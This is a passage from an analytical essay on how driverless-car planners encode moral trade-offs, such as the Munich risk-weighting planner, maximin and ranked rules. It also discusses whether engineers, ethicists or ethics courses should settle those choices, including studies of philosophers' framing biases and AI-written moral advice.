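Geisslinger and colleagues tested three versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated scenes from cities, country roads and motorways in Europe, the United States and China. Some scenes reproduced recorded traffic, and others were made by hand, some of them deliberately dangerous. The "ethical" version gave the principles equal weights, the "selfish" one minimised the risk to the car itself, and the "standard" one ignored risk. Since most risks were close to zero, they compared the 100 highest risks for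 each group of road users.

The ethical and selfish versions, which both considered risk, made everyone safer than the standard version did. The ethical version put the car at about the same risk as the selfish version did, but put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at significantly lower risk. IEAI, the Munich institute for AI ethics that took part in the project, singles out cyclists as people a selfish algorithm would put in more danger. Even under the ethical version, pedestrians and cyclists faced higher risks than others, because a collision hurts them more.

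The simulated crashes give weaker support, because the total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish versions. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in their risk model. The comparison of risks is also slightly circular, since it measures success by the same estimates that the planner is designed to reduce. It shows that the planner shifts estimated risk as intended, but it does not yet show that fewer cyclists would be hurt. The other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test.

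The planner's public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, lets a user choose the weights by typing "ethical", "ego" or "standard" after the word "weights" in the command that starts the program. This choice changes how the car treats everyone around it.

### A successor, and the road

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo objected soon after the Munich planner appeared that it takes some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles may directly oppose one another in certain situations, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026). A weighted sum cannot reconcile opposed principles, but it ensures that the car still has a path to follow.

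Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, that driver does not know what the car is about to do, so the manoeuvre may seem safe from the car and dangerous from the other vehicle. Their own planner also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's next move. Its "egoistic" setting minimises risk from the car's perspective, its "altruistic" setting minimises risk from everyone else's, and its "collective" setting minimises the average of the two.

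The simulations covered 683 scenes, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one left turn, the egoistic car pulled out ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let it pass. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making the others much safer than the collective setting did.

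These percentages depend heavily on the model. The researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, and a driver who is unsure what a car will do is not necessarily in more danger from it. The collective setting also weights the two perspectives equally, which is another moral choice, though a natural one.

No operator of driverless cars has announced that it uses any of these planners. When TUM described its algorithm in 2023, the researchers had tested it only in simulation and planned to try it on the road in their research vehicle, EDGAR. The public code was still a research tool. According to TUMFTM, running it on all 2,000 scenes took about 48 hours in ten parallel threads, or roughly 14 minutes of computing per scene. Since Waymo does not explain its own trade-offs, outsiders cannot compare them with the Munich formula.

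### Putting the worst-off first

If the trouble lies in choosing weights, one might look for an algorithm that has none. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed one in 2017, based on the work of John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles people would accept for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He argued that they would use *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Leben's algorithm applies this to collisions:

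1. For each possible manoeuvre, the car estimates every person's chance of survival.
2. It finds the lowest of these chances for each manoeuvre.
3. It takes the manoeuvre for which this lowest chance is highest.
4. If there is a tie, it compares the next-lowest chances, and so on.

Geoff Keeling, another philosopher, objected in 2018 that this gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off person. Suppose that if a car swerves, it will certainly kill one man on the pavement but leave five people in the road unharmed. If it goes straight on, the man will be safe, but each of the five will have only a 1% chance of surviving. The lowest chance of survival is 0% if the car swerves and 1% if it doesn't, so the algorithm sends the car straight on, killing 4.95 people on average instead of the one who would die if it swerved.

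Self-interested people would also be unlikely to agree to such a rule. Someone who thought she was equally likely to be any of the six would have an 83% chance of surviving if the car swerved, but only a 17.5% chance if it went straight. The economist John Harsanyi made this kind of argument against Rawls. Rawls replied that people in his imagined situation would have no basis for assuming equal chances, and so would protect themselves against the worst outcome.

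Leben could avoid the result by treating 0% and 1% as a tie, which would be reasonable given how rough the car's estimates are. The car would then compare the next-lowest chances and swerve. But someone would have to decide how close two chances must be to count as tied, and that threshold would determine who dies, much as a weight does. Even without a threshold, adopting maximin in effect gives the worst-off person unlimited weight.

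### Claims, duties and costs

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) avoid committing the car to one moral theory. Their *ethical valence theory* gives every road user a claim on the car's behaviour. A pedestrian's claim to safety may be stronger than a passenger's if a collision would injure the pedestrian more seriously. But the passenger may expect some partiality from a car that acts on her behalf. When claims conflict, the car acts on the strongest.

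How much this partiality counts depends on the "moral profile" that somebody chooses for the car. In a simplified case, suppose a cyclist faces a harm of 0.8 and the passenger a harm of 0.5. The car protects the cyclist if the profile multiplies the passenger's 0.5 by 1.2, which gives 0.6, but protects the passenger if the profile doubles it to 1.0.

Evans and colleagues want to help regulators see what would follow from each profile, and do not recommend any particular one. They borrow from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who tests principles by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them. The designers carry out that test, and the car "simply acts on that principle which its human designers have chosen".

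At Stanford, the engineers J. Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton matched ethical theories to the parts of a car's planning software. A duty can become a hard constraint, like the distance from a pedestrian in Google's patent, while good and bad results go into the cost function. Suppose a broken-down car is blocking the lane and it is illegal to cross the solid double line into the next one. A program that treats the line as a constraint waits until the broken-down car is towed, whereas one that treats it as a cost drives around when the other lane is clear, as most human drivers would.

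In 2015 Gerdes and Thornton suggested ranking such rules in order of priority. The car should first avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then other objects, and should obey traffic law unless this conflicts with the first three rules. Two years later, they and two colleagues published a steering controller that applied ethical considerations in this way.

A strict order of priority works well when it is certain what the car will hit, but less well when only the risks are known. Suppose we add a path D to the earlier example, with a risk of 50 per million for the occupant and 1.2 for the cyclist. If the cyclist's safety always comes first, the car must choose D over C, which adds almost 49 per million to the occupant's risk to reduce the cyclist's by 0.1. Engineers can prevent this by ignoring differences in risk below a small threshold, or by replacing the constraint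 with a large penalty, but they have to decide how large the threshold or penalty should be.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that cars should do less of this balancing and should brake by default, rather than take evasive action, when a crash threatens. One of his reasons is that philosophers have never found a widely accepted explanation of why a bystander may divert the trolley but not push the man off the bridge. Thomson later gave up the view that the bystander may divert it. A braking rule is easy to compute and check, but it also distributes risk, as the example of the motorcyclist close behind showed. Hölzer warns that a system can reduce the number of crashes while shifting harm from people in cars to more vulnerable road users.

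### The missing standard

Each of these planners can choose a path from a set of estimates and a rule, though it may have to approximate where an exact search would be intractable. They can choose different paths because their designers started from different principles. So "incomputable" in this debate often means that the question lacks an agreed standard, the last of the four meanings set out at the beginning.

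Programmers can learn from the mistakes of a chess program or a weather forecast because they know what counts as success, which is winning the game or correctly predicting the next day's weather. But if a car takes path C and an occupant is hurt, the injury does not show that path A was the right choice, because everyone already knew that C carried more risk for occupants.

Experts do not supply the standard either. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar of computer scientists, philosophers and others, Fisher, List and colleagues conclude that nobody has completely formalised common-sense morality, and that even moral philosophers disagree about which judgements are correct. They describe a general format, developed by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, that can represent a large class of moral theories. It represents a theory by listing the features of an action that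 matter in a given context and ranking the possible combinations of those features. A programmer could use the format for a utilitarian car or for one that respects duties, but would have to get the list and the ranking from somewhere else.

Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, compare moral theories to general relativity and quantum mechanics, which are inconsistent with each other but which physicists use where each works best. Similarly, Furey and Hill think that no existing moral theory captures the whole of morality, though several are useful. In one of their cases, a car that cannot stop must hit one of two vehicles, one with a passenger wearing a seat belt and the other with a passenger who is not. A car programmed to save the most lives would hit the vehicle with the belted passenger, who is likelier to survive.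 Furey and Hill think this would be immoral, partly because it matters whether a policy discourages recklessness. They suggest that a car could follow an "ugly disjunctive rule", which treats different kinds of cases differently, instead of a single simple principle.

Such a rule would be computable. It would also work well in cases people agree about, and Furey and Hill are probably right that people agree about more of them than the trolley debate suggests. But agreement that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge does not help an engineer choose between paths A and C.

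Even without a complete standard, some answers are better than others. Almost everyone can agree to rule out path B, which is worse than C for both people. People who disagree about weights may also choose the same path. If one person gives total risk a weight of 1 and another gives it a weight of 7, with the other weights at 1, both will choose C. A planner could try every combination of weights that a reasonable person might hold and, if one path is best under all of them, take it. Only the remaining cases would need a contested choice, though somebody would still have to decide which weights are reasonable.

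The effect of equal weights depends on how one measures each principle, so they aren't a neutral solution for those cases. The Munich formula uses average risk, whereas the example of the three paths used total risk. With two people, averaging halves the figure, so the weight at which the car switches from C to A rises from 8 to 16. A designer who sets every weight to 1 therefore gives total risk half as much influence in the version that uses the average, perhaps without noticing.

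Another approach is to treat each principle's weight as the probability that the principle is correct. This suits someone who believes there is a right answer but does not know what it is. She must still decide how probable each principle is, and how a loss of equality compares with an increase in total risk if both matter. People who disagree about ethics are likely to disagree about these figures too.

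Geisslinger and colleagues, who built the Munich planner, leave both the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a "social consensus" among road users. In her doctoral thesis, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, Poszler (2024) says that companies need to program such decisions in advance, but that how to build high-level values into AI systems remains unsolved.

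## What engineers know and what ethicists know

The Munich planner cannot run until somebody sets its weights and its maximum acceptable risk. According to the fifth step of the argument, engineers would choose these values because they write the program. But in a large company, the person who enters a value into the software is often not the person who chose it. And if choosing well takes moral knowledge more than technical knowledge, the company might do better to ask an ethicist.

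### Designers and coders

In *Self-Driving Cars*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) distinguish designers from coders. A designer helps make higher-level decisions, such as whether the car will rely on input from its user. A coder mostly implements the designer's specifications and makes lower-level decisions along the way. The line between them is not always sharp, and some designers are not engineers.

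Designers make most of the choices described so far, such as how much weight to put on delay. But a coder's decisions can also affect who gets hurt. Suppose a designer specifies that the car must keep 1.5 metres from cyclists, and the lidar places a cyclist between 1.4 and 1.6 metres away. If the coder uses the middle of that range, the car stays where it is. If the coder uses the nearest edge, the car moves 10 centimetres further from the cyclist, and perhaps closer to a truck. The specification doesn't cover this choice, and the designer may never hear about it.

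Managers can restrict the choice without changing the program. If they insist that trips take no longer than they would with a human driver, the designer can't slow the car much near parked vans.

With so many people involved, each may think someone else is responsible. Borenstein and colleagues answer with "The Rules", a set of principles that computing professionals, engineers and ethicists drew up. Under these principles, the people who design, develop or deploy a technology are responsible for its foreseeable effects, and nobody's responsibility shrinks because more people join the project. If ten engineers approve a setting that they know will endanger cyclists, each is fully responsible for it. A coder who sees only one part of the system may be able to foresee less than a designer, and would then be responsible for less.

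They disagree with the philosopher Richard De George, who wrote a well-known analysis of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose rear fuel tank could endanger people in a collision. De George thought engineers had to meet the safety standards of their time but generally should not have to challenge their managers, because doing so could end their careers. He gave regulators the main responsibility for correcting such faults. Borenstein and colleagues reply that the Pinto did meet the rear-end collision standards of its day, and that standards for driverless cars were developing more slowly than the cars. De George's point about careers still has some force, especially for a junior coder who notices a problem in someone else's decision.

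### What a professional code asks of an engineer

American engineering codes require engineers to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public. Borenstein and colleagues say that it can be unclear how to apply this requirement to a particular case, and that the codes offered little specific guidance on driverless cars. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) Board of Ethical Review applies the society's code to described cases, including Case 16-5, which is about a driverless car.

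In NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, the Board considers Engineer A, a consultant to a carmaker on a team that assesses risks. The team has to recommend what the car should do when it cannot avoid a crash. The car could give priority to its passengers or choose whatever does the least harm to anyone involved. In the second case, it might hit a telephone pole, seriously but not fatally injuring some passengers, to avoid a possibly fatal collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

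The Board based much of its answer on an earlier case about software for facilities such as nuclear plants. The engineer in that case knew that the software met existing standards but might fail stricter upcoming ones. Further tests would be expensive and delay the software by at least six months. The Board held that the engineer should recommend the tests on technical grounds alone, so that the company could make an informed decision. It gave Engineer A similar duties: to take a full part in the team's work, state safety concerns clearly, look for technical ways to reduce the risks and, if necessary, propose further study before anyone uses the system.

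All this would be good advice on almost any engineering project, but it leaves open what the car should do. The Board addressed that in its final sentence, which requires Engineer A to state that the vehicle's prime ethical obligation is "to minimize harm to affect the least number of persons".

This combines two aims that can conflict, even in the Board's own example. Suppose hitting the pole would seriously injure three passengers, while carrying on would kill one pedestrian. The car would harm the fewest people by hitting the pedestrian, but it would presumably do the least harm by hitting the pole, because a death is worse than three non-fatal injuries. An engineer turning the Board's sentence into a cost function would have to choose between these aims.

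The code does not support either reading over the other. Passengers are members of the public too, and an engineer cannot avoid all harm when every path causes some. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would reject both readings in cases where the car has to sacrifice an innocent bystander to reduce the total harm. So the Board took a side in an unsettled moral dispute without arguing for it. In the earlier case it had asked for a recommendation based only on technical findings, but no crash test could confirm the principle it told Engineer A to state. Still, the Board required Engineer A only to state the principle, and the company could then decide otherwise.

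### The case for moral experts

If engineers' training does not equip them to choose between such principles, ethicists' training might. *Moral expertise* means being more reliable than others at reaching or justifying moral judgements. A person may be good at one of these and poor at the other. McDowell's kind person reliably sees what kindness requires but may be unable to explain how, and a clever philosopher may argue well for a mistaken conclusion.

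In the mid-twentieth century, several leading philosophers denied that their subject gave them any moral expertise. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. In his view, moral philosophy only analyses what people are doing when they make such judgements. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. He also compared ethical theory to the mathematics of a golf ball's flight, which does not help anyone play golf well. Singer (2015) quotes both in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*.

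Peter Singer attacked this view in *Moral Experts* (Singer, 1972). One of his targets was Gilbert Ryle's argument that knowing right from wrong is mostly a matter of caring about it, so that an honest man is not an expert in anything. Singer replied that caring is not enough when values conflict. If a rich man overpays you, honesty requires you to tell him, but charity might lead you to give the money to famine relief. Singer's positive argument runs as follows:

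1. No society has a perfect and undisputed moral code, so a good person sometimes has to work out what to do.
2. This involves gathering information, selecting what is relevant, combining it with a moral view and guarding against one's own bias. Someone who wonders whether to eat meat, for instance, needs facts about animals' suffering and has to allow for liking the taste.
3. All of this is difficult, and a person who knows moral concepts and arguments well, and has plenty of time, can be expected to reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who does not.
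4. So moral expertise is possible, and moral philosophers are well placed to have it.

The argument is partly persuasive, but a "soundly based" conclusion can still be wrong. Two of the advantages in the argument, information and time, also have nothing to do with philosophy. For driverless cars, much of the relevant information is about sensors, braking distances and injuries, and engineers know more about these than ethicists do.

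In his 2015 lecture, Singer says philosophers can also show people that their beliefs conflict. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but do not condemn someone who fails to save a child abroad at a similar cost. An engineer might likewise believe both that the company never trades safety for convenience and that its cars should not crawl past every parked van, and a philosopher can point out the conflict. However, as Singer says of his own examples, people can resolve the conflict by giving up either belief, and pointing it out does not establish which one they should give up.

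### The case against deferring to them

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects four common reasons for doubting philosophers' expertise: that philosophers disagree radically, that nobody can reliably identify the experts, that ethics is not objective enough for expertise, and that ordinary people do not take moral experts' advice. He doubts their expertise instead because modern moral philosophers treat even a highly developed theory as resting in the end on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. A philosopher who tests a theory against those precepts therefore has no source of moral knowledge that ordinary people lack.

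Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, rejects this argument. A shared starting point doesn't seem to show that nobody can get further than anyone else, since a chess champion knows the same rules as a beginner. But disputed moral cases, unlike chess, have no agreed standard of success, so a philosopher may well be better than an engineer at judging them without being able to prove it.

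Archard allows that philosophers may have limited expertise, because only they can fully develop a set of moral judgements. He still thinks they should not want others to defer to them, for reasons of autonomy and democracy. Authority does need a justification separate from knowledge.

A company that wanted to defer to ethicists would also have to decide which one to follow. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes a program called MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate this kind of expertise. A medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. The ethicist also indicated which response was right overall. The program then searched for a rule that explained all the verdicts. It needed one definite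 answer to each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it could predict what its own trainer would say.

A more modest role avoids this difficulty. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) argues that philosophers help people make more informed choices by setting out the advantages and drawbacks of different views, though people may still disagree about how much each drawback matters. In the example of the three paths past a cyclist, an ethicist could point out two things the engineers might not have noticed: path B is worse than C for both people, and equal weights are not neutral. The ethicist could then explain the reasons for choosing A or C, but would have no special standing to decide between them.

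### Testing philosophers on the trolley problem

If philosophers judge moral cases more reliably than others, irrelevant details should influence them less. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested this twice. In the earlier experiment, reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the order in which people read moral scenarios affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's.

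Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to give expertise a better chance to make a difference. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before answering each question, and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case and different ways of describing it.

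Each participant read the switch version of the trolley case and either the push or the trapdoor version, and rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Among those given the push version, 24% rated the two actions the same when they read the switch case first, and 45% did when they read the push case first. Among those given the trapdoor version, the share rose from 46% when the switch case came first to 70% when the trapdoor case did. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other participants.

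Professors who specialised in ethics did no better. Depending on the order, 26% or 56% of them rated the two cases equally, compared with 42% or 52% of the other philosophers. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that specialising helps.

Another part of the experiment changed only the wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people if nobody acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average. Other participants read a similar problem that described the same kind of choice by the number who would die. In the disease case, "200 will be saved" and "600 will die" mean the same thing, but the wording greatly affected how many people chose the gamble.

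| Group | Chose the gamble when reading about deaths | Chose the gamble when reading about people saved |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

These figures come from the first such problem that each participant saw. Neither the enforced delay nor familiarity with the effect detectably reduced it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman consider whether participants understood "200 will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which could make the shift rational. But if they had, the same wording should have produced the same pattern in the second problem, where the answers instead moved closer to an even split.

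The experiment tested quick verdicts on short cases, and philosophers may do better when they have months to write an article and colleagues to criticise it. Their views on general principles also moved less than their verdicts. When asked whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, 59% of philosophers said yes after seeing the cases in one order and 62% after the other, though the earlier experiment had found a larger shift. The results count against asking an ethicist for an instant ruling on a case, but they are less informative about the value of a carefully argued report.

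They also suggest a precaution for anyone who asks experts about a driving program. In the earlier example, changing the fleet from path A to path C would spare 35 cyclists a year from serious harm and seriously harm 50 more occupants. A panel's answer might depend on which of these effects it heard first, or on whether it heard about people spared or people harmed. A company could give each version to half of the panel and compare the answers. If they differed, the company would know not to treat the panel's verdict as a finding about ethics.

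### A chatbot and the Ethicist

Another way to test moral expertise is to ask people whose advice they prefer. In the 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, people rated a language model's moral advice at least as highly as an ethicist's, but they were lay judges, who might miss subtle mistakes. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, therefore included judges with more relevant experience. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer 20 dilemmas that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered in The Ethicist, his New York Times column. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example of style, and chose dilemmas published after its release so that it could not have memorised his answers.

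The judges were 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online. They did not know who or what had written each answer. When they rated answers singly, they found Appiah's and the model's about equally useful. When they compared the two side by side, they preferred the model's 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the result is compatible with a clear preference for either Appiah or the model.

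In a separate experiment with 642 people, 72.6% of choices favoured a human adviser when participants had seen only the dilemmas. This fell to 53.2% when they could read both answers and knew the source of each, and to 46.3% when they could read both but didn't know the sources.

So a model that was already old in 2026 could write moral advice that people found as useful as a leading philosopher's. If usefulness to readers is a sign of moral expertise, the model had some, but readers may also reward advice for being clear, sympathetic or agreeable. PsyPost reports a separate study in which language models showed a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing, and tended to change their yes-or-no answers with the wording of the question. One of its researchers, Maier, warned that superficially compelling answers need not be sound. In traffic, a bias towards doing nothing could mean staying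 in the lane when swerving would save a life.

### Complaints from both sides

People trained in ethics complain that engineers do not treat ethics as a field of study. Sparrow writes that he has lost count of the panels on AI and ethics where nobody else had formally studied ethics. He says the same engineers and audiences would bristle if people with no engineering qualifications discussed engineering. He thinks few of them recognise that philosophers' disputes about ethics might have real intellectual content.

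Engineers complain in turn that ethicists ignore how the systems work, and they have dismissed the trolley problem partly for that reason. Borenstein and colleagues, who write about ethics themselves, think subtler design questions need attention too. They ask, for instance, whether passengers will panic when they cannot control a car that is working normally, and whether grabbing the wheel in an emergency would endanger them more than leaving the car alone.

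Both complaints seem fair, and each side's ignorance can spoil the other's work. Suppose an ethicist recommends that cars leave extra room for children. An engineer may know that the cars' cameras often mistake a short adult for a child at 40 metres, and miss children who are partly hidden by parked cars. The rule would protect some adults and overlook the children in most danger, so it might be better for cars to slow down wherever children are likely to be. An engineer may also report that the cameras recognise 99% of pedestrians without asking whether most of the pedestrians they miss use wheelchairs.

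### Philosophers inside AI companies

Some AI companies now employ philosophers alongside their engineers. The best known is Amanda Askell, who studied at New York University and Oxford, worked at OpenAI, and moved in 2021 to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (Observer). Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* also lists Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel and at least four others at Google DeepMind. Levinstein works on decision theory and is giving up a tenured post at the University of Illinois, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). DeepMind has also hired Henry Shevlin from Cambridge to work on machine consciousness and people's relationships with AI.

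Nobody seems to have good industry-wide figures on how many philosophers AI companies have hired. Benjamin Sutherland, who reported on the trend for The Economist, says in KALW's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* that he could not get any, but that the philosophers hold fairly senior positions. They write documents such as Google's AI Principles and the "constitutions" that set out how a model should behave. Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, a reprint of Sutherland's article, reports that Askell led the work on the latest constitution for Claude, a 78-page document that Anthropic published in January 2026. Constitutions for Claude have drawn on Kant, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Carlsmith wrote that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and constitution.

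This arrangement shows that the fifth step of the argument describes a common practice but not a necessary one. A philosopher can be one of the designers, in Borenstein and colleagues' sense, and engineers can then train the model to behave as the document describes.

Carmakers could copy only part of the arrangement. A language model works with language, so it can learn from a sentence such as "take particular care with vulnerable people". For a driving program, somebody has to translate that sentence into weights or training examples. Much of the moral disagreement would arise during the translation, and a philosopher who left before then would miss it.

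Some philosophers already work on cars. Фокус's *Від безробітних до затребуваних*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times article, reports that Anthropic and DeepMind each employ at least six philosophers, and that those at DeepMind work on subjects including the ethics of autonomous vehicles. Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Waymo whose work at Stanford matched ethical theories to parts of a car's software, told The Economist that the trend is to make driving software more consequentialist. That is a change of moral approach, and it would be useful to know who at the companies had a say in it.

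Critics suspect that companies hire philosophers largely for show, a practice known as *ethics-washing*. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* collects several versions of this charge. Employing philosophers suggests to the public that a company cares about safety and that its models are advanced enough to deserve serious thought. The philosophers' research may become marketing. Even those who can work on whatever they like are paid by a company that answers to its investors.

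Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, replies that the companies are hiring good people who "probe the issues", not just people suited to public relations. He taught Shevlin, so he knows the work of at least one of them well, though he may not be a neutral judge. His reply answers only part of the charge, because a company can hire an excellent philosopher and still ignore their advice. Akyol (2026) raises a related worry in *Thinkers Into Hinkers?*, that institutional pressure will lead philosophers to apply a company's framework and stop questioning whether it is legitimate.

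A company giving something up on moral grounds would be better evidence of influence. Oisín Keohane, a philosopher at Dundee, thinks that anyone who sells philosophy as a guarantee of ethical AI is overselling it. But he points out that Anthropic refused to let the American government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons (University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026)). The company was willing to turn down a powerful customer, which is hard to dismiss as mere show. The philosophers may not have been responsible, though, since executives, lawyers or engineers might have insisted on the same limits. A carmaker would provide similar evidence if it delayed a release or accepted slower trips to change a setting that an ethicist had objected to.

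## Whether ethics education would equip engineers to make these choices

Even a carmaker that employs several philosophers could not put one beside every engineer. When a coder decides which edge of a lidar reading to use for a cyclist's position, an ethicist will hear about it only if the coder realises that the decision could hurt someone. This is part of the case for the argument's sixth step, that engineers themselves need ethics education.

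In *Automotive Ethics 2.0*, a lecture at Stony Brook University in New York, Schäfer (2019) said that engineering had become too important to leave to the engineers. He proposed that all engineering students take a three-credit ethics course, which at an American university usually means about three hours of class a week for one term. He reasoned that engineers have to prepare driving programs for accidents and dilemmas, while engineering has no universal ethics for machines, and building any one philosophical theory into a car would seem arbitrary. But if choosing any theory would be arbitrary, it is not obvious how a course would help an engineer choose, and the answer depends largely on what the course is for.

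### Four aims

A course might teach an engineer to do any of the following:

- *notice* that a technical choice, such as a weight on comfort, affects somebody's safety
- *reason* about the choice, by working out who gains, who loses and what could justify it
- *act* on the conclusion, even at some cost to herself
- *pass the choice on* when other people have a better right to make it

The earlier steps most directly support teaching engineers to notice ethical choices. If a program trades one person's risk against another's through settings that look technical, the people who work with those settings may be the only ones who can notice it. This is why Borenstein and colleagues want designers to exercise their "moral sensitivity." They recommend the philosopher Philip Brey's method, in which designers forecast a technology's consequences, compare them with moral values and principles, and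 evaluate the problems they find.

Whether engineers also need to reason better about ethics depends on why no program can compute the right answer. If the obstacle is undecidability or intractability, they need better software more than moral philosophy. If moral judgement cannot be codified, practice on many cases should help more than lectures on theories, since the kind person McDowell describes did not learn kindness from a set of rules. If people lack an agreed standard, an engineer can learn the arguments for each side, but she may reason very well and still have no way to get the sides to agree.

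The argument has no premise about whether engineers would act on their ethical judgments. An engineer may see that a setting endangers cyclists and leave it unchanged because her manager wants the release out by Friday.

According to the fourth step, whoever writes the program settles a moral question that computation does not. An engineer who does this for millions of strangers has reason to ask whether the decision is hers to make, which supports teaching engineers to pass the choice on. That aim fits awkwardly with the sixth step as people usually understand it, because a course that achieved it would prepare engineers to make fewer of these choices.

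### Courses, credits and embedded modules

ABET, which accredits most American engineering degrees, requires graduates to be able to recognise their ethical responsibilities in engineering situations and make informed judgements that consider the effects on society. Each university decides how to teach this, so a degree can meet the requirement with a separate course, a few lectures or a project.

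A separate ethics course has to compete for time. Schäfer showed his audience emails about a three-credit ethics course his department wanted to offer master's students. A professor of mechanical engineering objected that "Ethics is not an academic subject in engineering/science/technology" and suggested online training, or one credit at most. A professor of applied mathematics agreed on one credit and mentioned that students there took a non-credit ethics course that met for an hour a week for eight weeks, with a different professor each week. The mathematician conceded the same day, after one of Schäfer's colleagues brought up the financial modellers behind the crash of 2008.

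Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which began in 2017, avoids this competition by sending philosophers into existing computer science courses. The philosopher and the course's instructor pick an ethical problem that arises from the technical material, and the philosopher teaches a class on it, usually with an assignment. Students might discuss what makes a classifier discriminatory in the same week they learn to train one. Each module is short, so the programme relies on students encountering several during their degree.

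The sociologist Erin Cech gives a reason to prefer embedding ethics in technical courses. In an interview with NSPE, she describes a belief among engineers that they can and should keep cultural and political issues separate from technical work. Instructors set technical problems with little context and leave the social questions to the ethics class, so students could easily conclude that those questions are for someone else to deal with.

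### A driverless car in the classroom

Dodig Crnkovic's lecture for technical students in Sweden, *Ethics in Human-centric Design*, uses driverless cars as its main case. She tells the students that the trolley problem is unsolvable "by construction", since every choice of whom to kill is bad, and that the real engineering problem is how not to kill. She then explains that in practice sensors could fail, attackers could get into the car's systems, or nobody might be able to say who is responsible. The students discuss the case in small groups for fifteen minutes, and she recommends adequate ethics training for the engineers involved.

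The lecture broadens students' idea of what counts as an ethical problem in a car. But it also teaches, as if philosophers had settled the matter, that the tunnel case has no right answer because every option is bad. That is doubtful, since one bad option can still be better than the others, and Crisp, for one, suspects that the case does have a right answer.

An embedded module could get further with a few lines of code. Suppose students on a motion-planning course write a program that decides how much room to leave when overtaking a cyclist. It gives each possible gap the score

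J(x) = s/x + kx

where x is the gap in metres, s is the weight on safety, and k is the weight on comfort, because passengers feel a wide swerve more than a narrow one. A little calculus shows that the score is lowest when x = √(s/k). With s = 4 and k = 1, the car leaves 2 metres. The instructor now reports that passengers find the ride jerky and asks the students to raise k to 4. The ride improves, and the car leaves 1 metre.

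Nobody has mentioned the cyclist, and most students will probably have halved her clearance without thinking of it as a decision about her. The exercise teaches them to notice such decisions. The law doesn't settle the matter, since many American states require a gap of only three feet, about 0.9 metres, and the new setting complies. If the students decide that she should have at least 1.5 metres, they can calculate that k must not exceed about 1.8. But they can't use the formula to decide whether 1.5 metres is the right figure, or how much jerkiness a passenger should accept for it. The instructor might finish by asking for half a page that explains to someone who doesn't program how k affects cyclists and who ought to choose it, a skill an engineer could use at a company the following year.

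### Trials of ethics teaching

The older reviews of ethics teaching were discouraging. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009) combined 26 evaluations of programmes for scientists and found a modest overall benefit. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* combined results from 25 programmes for business students and found a minimal effect on their ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness.

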